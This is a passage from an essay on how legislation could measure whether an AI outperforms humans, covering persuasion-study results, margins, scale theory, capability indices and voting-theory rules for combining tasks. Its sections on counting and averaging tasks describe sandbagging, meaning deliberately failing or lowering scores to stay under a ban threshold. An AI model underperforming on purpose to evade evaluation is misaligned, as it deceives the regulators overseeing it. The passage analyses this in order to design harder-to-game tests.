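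Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, while the ratio of the two effects had risen from 1.8 to almost 5. Under a law that expressed the required margin as a ratio, the AI would count as further ahead after most of its advantage had disappeared. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

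### Could people close the gap?

The same study is unusual because the researchers tried hard to help the humans win, which is necessary to show that a lead is too large to close. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid for about eight hours of research each and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat all of these groups.

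They then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, the AI's lead was 4.1 points, though the improvement was small enough to be chance. Of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, the highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Under the researchers' model, a new person from any of these groups had less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI.

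But the gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length. Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and the limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

A team is therefore the obvious next test. A debater with several researchers supplying facts and typing replies might make many more claims per conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try this. The contest also took place in writing between strangers, which suits an AI better than a canvasser used to talking face to face. The study gives strong evidence that no single person could close the gap under its conditions. A team plainly can close the gap on the contracts, but the study leaves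 open whether one could do so here.

The claim that no team could ever do better covers everything people might try, so no trial can prove it. A workable rule would have to specify the human team's resources, such as five experts with a week to prepare, so that a trial could test whether the team catches up with the AI.

### A small or a large margin for a preventive ban

A legislator who wants to stop a dangerous system before it does harm faces the same trade-off Marks faced with vaccines. The law would ban systems that are hardly better than people if it required a very small margin, and it might take effect too late if it required a very large one.

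How late depends on the rate of progress. Suppose an AI starts level with the average lawyer, with an error rate of 10% that halves every year.

| Required lead | AI's error rate when it gets there | Time after drawing level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10% | None |
| 3 points | 7% | 6 months |
| 6 points | 4% | 16 months |
| 9 points | 1% | 3 years and 4 months |

Each additional three points takes longer to gain than the last three, and a rule that required a lead of more than ten points would never take effect. Testing adds further delay. If the regulator tests once a year and requires a three-point lead, an AI that narrowly misses it this year will be about 6.5 points ahead by the next test. If harm began at a six-point lead, even a three-point requirement would be too lenient.

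If the required margin were zero, an AI exactly as good as the lawyers would come out ahead in about half of all tests by chance, and a developer facing a prison sentence for exceeding the threshold could reasonably complain. A zero margin would also cover many useful and harmless tools if a law applied it to one task at a time. The definitions discussed earlier require leads on many tasks, which removes part of this objection.

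An AI can be dangerous without any lead over humans. The slowed-down AI was only as persuasive as a coached debater, but a company could run a million copies of it at once, far more than the number of champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach tends to matter more than its persuasiveness. It would probably be a mistake for a law about mass manipulation to apply only once AI significantly outperforms the best humans, since an AI that matched them could already do the harm.

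Waiting until no team can close the AI's lead looks even worse if the purpose is to keep AI under human control, because by then people would be unable to catch up with the system on the tasks where they might need to outdo it. The case for requiring a large lead is stronger when the law is meant to cover only extreme systems, which is the natural reading of "significantly outperform all humans", and when banning a merely good system would mean giving up a lot.

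Who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as the size of the margin. The FDA requires a company to show that its vaccine meets the standard, so an inconclusive result counts against the product. If an AI law required the regulator to prove that the AI's lead exceeds the margin, an inconclusive result would count in the product's favour. The law could instead require the developer to show that the lead is smaller than the margin, following the logic of a non-inferiority trial.

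Suppose the required margin over the best lawyer is two points. On 1,000 contracts, the confidence interval for the AI's lead runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points. The regulator couldn't prove that the lead is above two points, and the developer couldn't prove that it is below, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. On 10,000 contracts, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6, and the developer could show that the AI is under the limit. Putting the burden on the developer would give it a reason to run a large test, whereas under a rule like Chojecki's, a developer who wanted to avoid the label would prefer a small one.

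## Putting leads on different tasks on one scale

A required margin of two points is easy to apply to the contracts, where a point is always one contract in a hundred. But two points is a fifth of the scale on a task marked out of 10, and the margin has no meaning on a task scored in money. A law that covers many tasks therefore has to set a separate margin for each one or use a common unit.

A second invented task shows how much the comparison of leads depends on the unit. Twenty people and an AI each write an essay on the same question, and an examiner marks the essays out of 100. The people average 60 with a standard deviation of 12, the best of them gets 78, and the AI gets 80. As on the contracts, the AI is well ahead of the average person and slightly ahead of the best.

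| The AI's lead over the average person | Essays | Contracts | Larger lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 20 | 6 | Essays |
| AI's score divided by the human score | 1.33 | 1.07 | Essays |
| Human standard deviations | 1.67 | 2.0 | Contracts |
| Human shortfall from full marks divided by the AI's | 2.0 | 2.5 | Contracts |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 | Neither |

The shortfall is how far a score falls below full marks. The average writer loses 40 marks and the AI loses 20, while the average lawyer misjudges 10% of the contracts and the AI misjudges 4%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, so the average lawyer's log-odds are ln(90/10) = 2.20 and the AI's are ln(96/4) = 3.18.

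The exact tie in log-odds is a coincidence. The odds ratio is the score ratio multiplied by the shortfall ratio, and here 1.33 × 2.0 and 1.07 × 2.5 both equal 2.67, whose logarithm is 0.98.

### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how freely we can change the numbers without losing the information they carry.

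| Scale | What carries meaning | Permitted changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, counts |

(Below these he put the nominal scale, on which numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.)

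Temperature shows why the type of scale matters. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68, a factor of 1.36. Whether 20°C is "twice as hot" as 10°C therefore depends on the unit. Ratios between differences are the same in both units. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 25°C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

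Later theorists turned this into a rule. Roberts, whom *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes, calls a statement meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted change to its scales. He traces the definition to Patrick Suppes in 1959. A meaningful statement can be false. In Roberts's example, which appears in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, a man claims to weigh more than the zoo's elephant. His claim is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight.

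Whether the AI's lead in points is larger on the essays than on the contracts depends on the marking scale. With the essays marked out of 100, the AI leads by 20 points on the essays and 6 on the contracts. If the examiner marked the essays out of 20, the average writer would get 12 and the AI 16, and the lead of 4 would be smaller than the contracts' 6. The score ratio would still be 1.33, but it changes when a constant is added to every mark. If the marks ran from 300 to 400, the average would be 360 and the AI's mark 380, a ratio of 1.06, slightly below the contracts' 1.07. The essay lead in standard deviations is 1.67 on all three scales.

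Whether a test score is ordinal, interval or ratio depends on what we use it to measure. Stevens put counting foremost among the ratio scales, so we can say without qualification that the average lawyer makes 2.5 times as many errors as the AI. The same score supports weaker claims about skill, because nobody knows whether going from 90% to 91% takes as much extra skill as going from 98% to 99%. A table that Stevens published in 1959, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which count standard deviations from the average, as interval with a question mark.

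Essay marks aren't counts of anything. Suppose a stricter examiner squares every mark and divides by 100, so that 60 becomes 36, 80 becomes 64 and 100 stays 100. Every essay keeps its rank, but the other measures of the AI's lead all change. If the original marks follow a bell curve, the writers' average falls to about 37, and the AI's lead grows from 20 points to 27. The score ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.71, the lead in standard deviations rises from 1.67 to 1.83, and the shortfall ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

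Taken strictly, the rule would forbid even averaging essay marks, which many researchers think goes too far. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often got useful results from averaging ordinal scores, and he saw little point in outlawing the practice. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply his categories today ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Adams, Fagot and Robinson argue more mildly in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics* that whether a statistic is appropriate depends on the statement someone makes with it. An average of ordinal marks would then be acceptable if the conclusion held under every permitted change.

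Dzhafarov goes further in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* and argues that any unambiguous statement that fails the rule can be reworded to pass it by spelling out the constants that depend on the choice of scale. "Twice as hot" becomes "twice as many degrees above the freezing point of water", which is true or false regardless of the thermometer's scale. Similarly, a law could require a lead of 20 marks under a named marking scheme, and courts could apply it. But the rewording wouldn't show whether 20 marks under that scheme is a bigger lead than six points on the contracts, as a common scale should.

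### Percentiles and the chance of beating a person

If human scores follow a bell curve, the AI is at the 95th percentile of writers and the 98th percentile of lawyers. A percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change under any of the changes in the previous examples, including squaring the marks.

Converting leads to percentiles puts them on one scale but discards their size. If an AI at the 98th percentile eliminated all 40 of its errors in judging contracts, it would rise only to the 99.96th. Once an AI has beaten everyone in the sample, its percentile is the same whether it won narrowly or overwhelmingly.

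The chance of beating a randomly chosen person gives the same figures, 95% and 98%, if the AI scores the same each time and each side does the whole task. Like Elo ratings, though, this chance depends on what counts as one contest. An AI whose essays always got 80 would beat a random writer on one essay 95% of the time, while on a single contract the AI's win rate against an average lawyer is only 53%, counting a tie as half a win.

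Equal steps in the log-odds of winning aren't necessarily equal steps in skill either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives the example of someone whose chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%. Each step adds one unit of log-odds, but the essay argues that we can't say the person gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time.

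### Human standard deviations

Dividing the lead by the human standard deviation keeps some of the information about size that a percentile discards, and the result is the same whether a task is marked out of 100 or out of 20. On both invented tasks, a perfect score is 3.33 standard deviations above the human average, so the AI's lead is 60% of the largest possible lead on the contracts and 50% on the essays.

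The weakness of this unit is that it depends on how much the people in the sample differ. If the law firm had trained its lawyers until their standard deviation was 1.5 points, with the same 90% average, the AI's lead would double to four standard deviations without any change in the AI. The unit becomes very small when people barely differ. Suppose people read a clock correctly 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. An AI that scored 99.5% would be only half a point better, but it would lead by five standard deviations, far more than on the contracts or the essays.

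The length of the test also affects the lead, because the measured spread includes luck. If chance affects each contract independently, it adds a spread of about 0.95 points to a lawyer's score on 1,000 contracts but 3 points on 100 contracts. Real differences between the lawyers account for a spread of about 2.85 points. On a test of 100 contracts, the measured standard deviation would be about 4.1 points, and the AI's lead would fall from 2.0 standard deviations to 1.45, below its lead on the essays. An examiner can estimate the spread due to luck and remove it, which gives a lead of about 2.1 standard deviations whatever the length of the test. A law that used this unit should require that correction.

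### Errors and log-odds

The client probably cares most about the ratio of errors, since 100 mistakes become 40. But the ratio doesn't show how common the mistakes were. If people are right 99.9% of the time and an AI is right 99.99% of the time, the people make ten times as many errors as the AI, compared with 2.5 times on the contracts. Yet the AI prevents only 9 errors per 10,000 items, while on the contracts it prevents 600.

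This measure also works only if the maximum score is attainable. Some examiners never give an essay more than 85. If the maximum is 85 instead of 100, the average writer falls short by 25 marks and the AI by 5, so the ratio rises from 2.0 to 5.0, twice the contracts' figure.

Log-odds treat success and failure symmetrically, and they have no upper limit, so they remain informative when both sides score above 99%. But calculating them requires scores with a floor and a ceiling. The natural floor for the contracts is 50%, because tossing a coin would be right about half the time. If we count only the part of each score above that, the lawyers have achieved 80% of what is possible and the AI 92%. The AI's lead rises to 1.06, so it no longer equals the lead on the essays. The essays have a deeper problem. A mark of 80 is not a success rate of 80%, so putting it into the formula doesn't give the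 odds of anything.

### Human time and money

A lead can also be expressed as how many times longer people would need to match the AI. In the contract test with different time limits, the lawyers scored 90% in half an hour and 97% in two hours. If their log-odds rise in proportion to the logarithm of the time between those points, they would reach the AI's 96% after about 87 minutes, or 2.9 times their usual half hour. Suppose the writers had three hours and would need 24 to match the AI's average of 80. That is 8 times as long, so the AI's lead is larger on the essays. Because time has a true zero, these ratios are the same in minutes or hours.

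A lead can't be converted into time if people can't catch up at all, as would happen if writers stopped improving at a score of 75 however long they took. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's time horizons also found that multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for an AI by the same amount.

Money has the advantage that amounts from different tasks can be added. At $60 per error, the AI's six-point lead is worth $3.60 per contract. Suppose a magazine would pay $40 more for an essay marked 80 than for one marked 60. The AI's lead is then worth $40 per essay, but a firm with 1,000 contracts gains $3,600 and a magazine with ten essays gains $400.

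Unlike the other units, money can also include severe failures. If a severe failure costs more than $1,260, the AI is worth less per contract than the average lawyer, before counting what either charges. An AI that is ahead in every other unit can therefore be behind in money.

But money measures only what someone will pay for, and the measurement changes whenever prices do. For example, the market price of finding software flaws would be a poor guide to how much harm an AI with that skill could do.

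### Ability scales built from many tests

Educational testers have a similar problem when they compare students who took different exams. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a version of it to AI models. Epoch AI now uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

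The basic formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

If two test-takers attempt the same benchmark, *D* cancels, and their lead in log-odds is the slope α times the lead in ability, so dividing by α gives the lead in ability. When we compare leads in plain log-odds, as in the table of the two tasks, we assume that every task has the same slope.

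The slopes can differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the essays had WeirdML's slope and the contracts had ARC-AGI's, the tied lead of 0.98 would become about 12 points of ability on the essays and 5 on the contracts.

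To estimate the three quantities, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the values that best fit them. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so we can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Because the data were average scores, not answers to individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions.

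The numbers on such a scale are partly a convention. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while the ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios between abilities are therefore meaningless, like ratios between temperatures in Celsius. GPT-5's ability is 1.15 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, but 1.3 to 1.5 times on Ho and colleagues' older scale, depending on the version of Claude.

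It is less obvious that differences are a matter of convention too. If we define θ = e^C and d = e^D, the formula becomes

expected score = θ^α / (θ^α + d^α)

Measuring ability by θ instead of *C* predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one measure over the other. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of *C* a year, which is linear growth. Measured by θ, the same models improved by a factor of 1.7 each year, which is exponential growth. *General capability* raises the same problem with the ECI and compares it with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same increment as the step from 85 to 100.

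An ability score on its own is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and publishes a chart that converts it back into expected scores on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues tried converting ability into METR's time horizon, using

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each additional unit of *C* then multiplies the horizon by 40. The formula gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Ability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Ho and colleagues still describe such conversions as fairly speculative.

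### One ability or several?

The formula assumes that a single number can describe everything a model is good at. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

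The assumption is much more damaging when we compare AI with people. If every slope is positive, whoever has the higher *C* has the higher expected score on every benchmark. An AI that truly outperformed people on one task would then outperform them on all tasks, and a regulator would need to test only one. The contract AI violates this even within one task, since it beats the lawyers on standard contracts and loses to them on unusual ones.

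*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found the same conflict in real data. Most people score nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can reproduce both orders. The paper therefore rates each test-taker on four abilities: Fluid Intelligence, Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities, and Legacy QA (older question-answering tests). Each benchmark weights these abilities differently, and the weighted sum replaces *C*, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another.

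The scales included nine groups of people alongside the models, from average adults to committees of experts. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. In the four-ability version, the best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge. On fluid intelligence, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts.

These placements are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability and that newer models tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of ten runs of the analysis reached a different solution, in which the best models were still behind the average person on fluid intelligence. The researchers also think the models' lead on science reflects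 breadth of recall more than research ability. On one chemistry benchmark, the experts scored 43% and the best model 81%.

With four abilities, there is no single rate for converting a lead on one task into a lead on another. Converting the essay lead into "ability" would first require deciding which abilities the essays need and how much of each.

### A definition that needs a common scale

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has one of the few definitions of superintelligence that put a figure on the lead. Under this definition, an AI is superintelligent if, on virtually all cognitive tasks, it is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional. The original wording is "2x greater", but a footnote to a related milestone shows that this means twice as large.

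This avoids choosing a separate margin for each task, since leads are measured in units of the human range. But the definition doesn't work when scores are measured in points. The best lawyer scores 5 points above the median lawyer (taking the median to equal the 90% average), so a superintelligent contract checker would have to lead the best lawyer by 10 points and score 105%. A perfect AI would lead by only 5. On the essays, a superintelligent AI would need 114 marks out of 100.

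In log-odds, the bar is quite low. The best lawyer's lead over the median is 0.75, so the AI needs a lead of 1.49 over the best lawyer, which it reaches at 98.8%. At 99.9%, the AI's lead would be about 5.3 times the best lawyer's, far more than the required factor of two.

| Unit of the gap, contracts only | Score needed | Ratio for the AI at 96% | Ratio for a perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 105% | 0.2 | 1 |
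| Log-odds | 98.8% | 0.3 | No limit |

The 98.8% bar seems far too low for anything called superintelligence. It allows about 12 errors in 1,000 contracts. Three lawyers as good as the best one, deciding each contract by majority vote, would make about 7 if their mistakes were independent.

The AI Futures Project doesn't use either unit. Its footnote describes a conversion in three steps:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the relevant group, for instance by sampling from parallel Earths.
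2. Find the percentile that the AI would have among them.
3. Convert the percentile into standard deviations above the median, using the bell curve.

If the best human is *s* standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 3*s* above the median. Because the method starts from a percentile, its result stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the order, while leads measured in points or log-odds can change. But the percentiles become impossible to observe.

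| The best human is | Standard deviations above the median | What the AI needs | Imagined people who would beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of the twenty lawyers | 1.67 | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| One person in a thousand | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| One person in a million | 4.75 | 14.3 | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁵ |

Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, which limits how high a percentile human data can support. This isn't a serious problem in a forecasting model, because the forecasters can assume a link between an AI's abilities and its percentile. An examiner, however, would have to extend the bell curve far beyond any data. On the contracts, the curve already breaks down at 3.33 standard deviations, where the score reaches 100%. The result would also depend heavily on how widely the examiner had searched for the best human.

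A further difficulty is that nobody can measure the median as the AI Futures Project defines it. It is the median score if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task, rather than the median among people who actually do the job. This definition sensibly stops the bar from depending on how selective a profession is. If the median were 85% instead of 90%, the score needed on the log-odds scale would rise from 98.8% to 99.5%, and the permitted errors would fall from about 12 per thousand to 5.

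### Separate margins instead of a common unit

A law could avoid a common scale by setting a margin for each task in that task's own unit. Clients and lawyers might agree that a three-point lead matters on the contracts, and teachers that a ten-mark lead matters on the essays, much as doctors choose the margin for a drug trial. Each test would then give a yes or a no, and nobody would have to decide whether a 20-mark lead is bigger than a six-point lead. But the results wouldn't show how far past the margin an AI is, and someone would have to set a margin for every task, possibly thousands of them.

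For a legislator who wants one formula, measuring the lead in human standard deviations is probably the best choice while the AI is within or just above the human range. The law would have to specify which people the AI is compared with and correct for the length of the test. For an AI far beyond that range, error counts are more informative where errors can be counted, and a time handicap is an alternative on tasks where people keep improving with more time.

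Whatever the unit, the law should name it before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, a developer could use the score ratio to report that its AI leads by only 7% on the invented contracts task, while its critics report that lawyers make two and a half times as many mistakes as the AI, and both reports would be true.

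## Turning results on many tasks into a legal threshold

A regulator that has measured an AI's lead on each task still needs a rule for combining those results into one verdict. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* pointed out that enforcing the Sanders–Casar ban would require regulators to decide when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities become unacceptable.

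A third invented task helps show how much the outcome depends on the rule. Twenty people and the AI each interview new clients to find out what the clients need, and an experienced colleague marks the interviews out of 100. The people average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI gets 65. Suppose the law has set a required margin for each task in advance.

| | Average person | AI | Lead | Required margin | Lead in human standard deviations |
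|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 90 | 96 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Essays | 60 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Interviews | 70 | 65 | −5 | 5 | −0.5 |

A law covering AIs that outperform people on most tasks would cover this one, which clears the margin on two out of three tasks. A law requiring an average lead of at least one standard deviation would also cover it, but barely, because its average lead is 1.06 standard deviations. A law requiring an AI to outperform people on every task would not cover it.

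### Counting the tasks

Counting the tasks an AI wins requires only a yes or no for each task, so nobody has to compare a lead on contracts with a lead on essays. The important decisions fall to whoever lists the tasks, sets the margins and chooses what share of the tasks the AI has to win. A court applying the Sanders–Casar phrase "most domains" would first need a list of the domains.

The list of tasks is easy to manipulate. The contract AI beats the lawyers on standard contracts but not on unusual ones. If the list treated these as separate tasks, the AI would clear the margin on two of four tasks, which isn't most of them, even though it had done the same work. Someone who wanted the ban to apply could instead split the essays into history and politics.

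A developer could also make its AI fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the ban applies to an AI that wins more than half of 100 tasks, an AI that wins 52 could avoid it by losing two more. Narrow losses would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. A regulator could make both kinds of manipulation harder by drawing the test at random from a large published catalogue of tasks, but someone would still have to write the catalogue.

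### Averaging the leads

An average takes the size of each lead into account, so it needs a common unit, and the choice of unit can decide the result. If leads are measured in standard deviations, a trivial task can dominate the average. On the clock-reading task, for example, a lead of half a point equals five standard deviations. Adding that task would raise the average lead from 1.06 to 2.04 standard deviations, and it would contribute more than the contract and essay tasks together.

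Averaging also rewards sandbagging on tasks the AI already loses. If the AI's interview mark fell from 65 to 63, its average lead would drop to 0.99 standard deviations and the ban would no longer apply. Under the counting rule, a worse interview would make no difference. A law could limit this manipulation by capping each lead at, say, three standard deviations in either direction, but the cap wouldn't have stopped this two-mark drop from lifting the ban.

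Averaging ratios is worse, because the result can depend on which side goes on top of the fraction. If an AI takes 1 minute on one task and 100 minutes on another, and people take 10 minutes on each, then whichever side's time is on top looks about five times slower on average.

| | Task A | Task B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's time divided by people's | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 | 1 |
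| People's time divided by AI's | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, either the AI is about five times slower than people or people are about five times slower than the AI, depending on which way round we write the ratios. Philip Fleming and John Wallace described this problem in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper about comparing the speed of computers. They recommended the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* ratios. Here it is √(0.1 × 10) = 1, a tie either way.

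The geometric mean gives the same verdict when the two sides are swapped because it amounts to averaging logarithms. The swap changes the sign of every logarithm, and so of their average. Leads measured as differences, such as those in human standard deviations or log-odds, have the same advantage.

James E. Smith objected in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that the geometric mean doesn't predict how long the work will take. In the example, the AI needs 101 minutes for the two tasks and people need 20, yet their geometric means are equal. When every result is in minutes, a regulator can add them up, weighting each task by how often people do it. The geometric mean is more useful when the results have different units and adding them would make no sense. However, if the AI scores zero on one task, its geometric mean is zero regardless of its other scores.

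### Looking only at the weakest task

A law could instead require the AI to outperform people even on its weakest task, which is the literal reading of "all cognitive tasks". If each task has its own margin, this is the same as counting the tasks on which the AI outperforms people and requiring 100%, and again nobody has to compare different tasks.

If the law requires the same margin on every task, the regulator has to find the task where the AI's margin over humans is smallest, and that depends on the unit. If the list had only the contracts and essays, the smallest margin would be on the contracts when measured in points and on the essays when measured in standard deviations.

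This rule is the easiest for a developer to evade, because failing one task keeps a system below the threshold. A developer could leave interview practice out of the AI's training and sell a system that outperforms people at everything else. Supporters of a ban would want to remove from the test every task that current systems do badly. Like other strict tests, the rule works better for permits than for bans, since an AI that replaces a whole profession should probably be at least adequate at every part of the job.

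### What social choice theory adds

Economists have long studied how to combine many people's preferences into one group decision, a field called social choice theory. Their findings also apply to sets of tasks if we treat each task as a voter that ranks the AI and the humans by performance.

With two sides, counting has a strong justification. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets four conditions:

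- It always gives a result, even if the result is a tie.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- If the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

Applied to a list of tasks, majority rule means counting the tasks that each side wins, with no required margin. Legislators might have good reasons to write a ban that breaks May's conditions. They may deliberately treat the two sides differently by requiring a lead on 95% of tasks, or think that hacking should count for more than reading clocks. The larger drawback of counting wins is that it ignores the size of each lead. An AI that is a tenth of a point ahead on 51 tasks and thirty points behind on 49 would count as outperforming people.

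Majorities can become inconsistent when there are three or more competitors. Suppose that two AIs and the average person rank as follows.

| | Contracts | Essays | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | AI A | AI B | People |
| Middle | AI B | People | AI A |
| Worst | People | AI A | AI B |

Of three tasks, AI A beats AI B on two, B beats people on two, and people beat A on two. A law against AIs that outperform people on most tasks would therefore ban B and allow A, although A is better than B on most tasks. The law is consistent because it compares each AI only with people, but the outcome would look odd to B's developer. These results would be a serious problem for a regulator that had to say which system was most capable overall.

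Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following: always produce a consistent overall ranking, agree with the voters when they are unanimous, rank any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, and avoid giving one voter complete control of the result.

The third of Arrow's requirements matters most for a law, because a rule that breaks it lets an unrelated system change the verdict. Suppose a regulator gives two points for first place on a task, one for second and none for third. An AI beats people on three tasks out of five and loses on the other two. Its developer then enters a second, weaker model that comes last on the three tasks and finishes between people and the AI on the other two. People now have seven points and the AI has six, so the AI no longer counts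 as outperforming them.

Arrow's theorem applies when we know only the order on each task. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that the theorem still holds if we also measure the size of differences for each voter (here, each task) separately. Being able to compare one voter's figures with another's does help. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977), Kevin Roberts (1980) and others worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows. John Weymark and Kai-yuen Tsui (1997) did the same for scales with a true zero, where ratios are meaningful even if the scales can't be compared with each other.

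| What we can compare | Rule it makes available | Result on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only which side did better on each task | Counting, if there are two sides | The AI wins two out of three |
| Whether the AI's position is better on one task than on another | The weakest task | Interviews, where the AI is behind |
| Whether a lead on one task is larger than a lead on another | The average lead | 1.06 standard deviations |
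| Ratios of scores within each task | The geometric mean | The AI's scores are 1.10 times people's |

The last row is valid only if the marks have a true zero. The contract scores do, but the essay and interview marks probably don't. A legislator who wants to average leads therefore has to defend the claim that a standard deviation on the essays is worth the same as one on the contracts. Counting the tasks on which the AI's lead exceeds a margin set for that task avoids this claim, but the people who set the margins have to make a similar judgement.

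### Leaving the judgement to experts

A law could also give all the results to a panel of experts and ask for a verdict. The panel can consider anything, including a severe failure that would not show up in an average, and it can notice that two tasks on the list are the same. The Sanders–Casar proposal includes a board of AI experts, but only to give the new federal agency independent scientific and technical advice, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

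The power then passes to whoever appoints the experts. Many of the people who best understand these systems work for the companies that build them, and others campaign for a ban. Some do both. The Los Angeles Times quoted an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who supported the bill. A government could get almost any verdict it wanted by choosing which qualified experts to appoint.

A panel also has to combine its members' opinions, so it faces the same voting problems. Suppose the law bans an AI that outperforms people on both contracts and essays, and three experts disagree about the evidence.

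| | Outperforms on contracts? | Outperforms on essays? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel bans the AI if it votes on each task and then applies the law, but allows the AI if it votes directly on the ban. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same problem in courts with several judges. The law would have to specify the voting procedure, or the panel's chair could choose the one that gave the result they preferred.

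Developers would also find it hard to predict a panel's verdict before spending billions of dollars on a system. That might be tolerable if the panel could only order more tests, but it would be much less tolerable if the verdict could send someone to prison.

### Whoever picks the test can pick the verdict

All four rules depend on a choice of tasks, and in 2026 critics argued that this choice is a form of power. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also sets when somebody can announce its arrival, and that the announcement can affect company valuations, contracts and regulation. The argument applies equally to benchmarks.

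To show this, Aguilera Briones used six approaches from the literature to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

| Approach | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Supported |
| Levels of capability | Not supported |
| Psychological theory of human abilities | Not supported |
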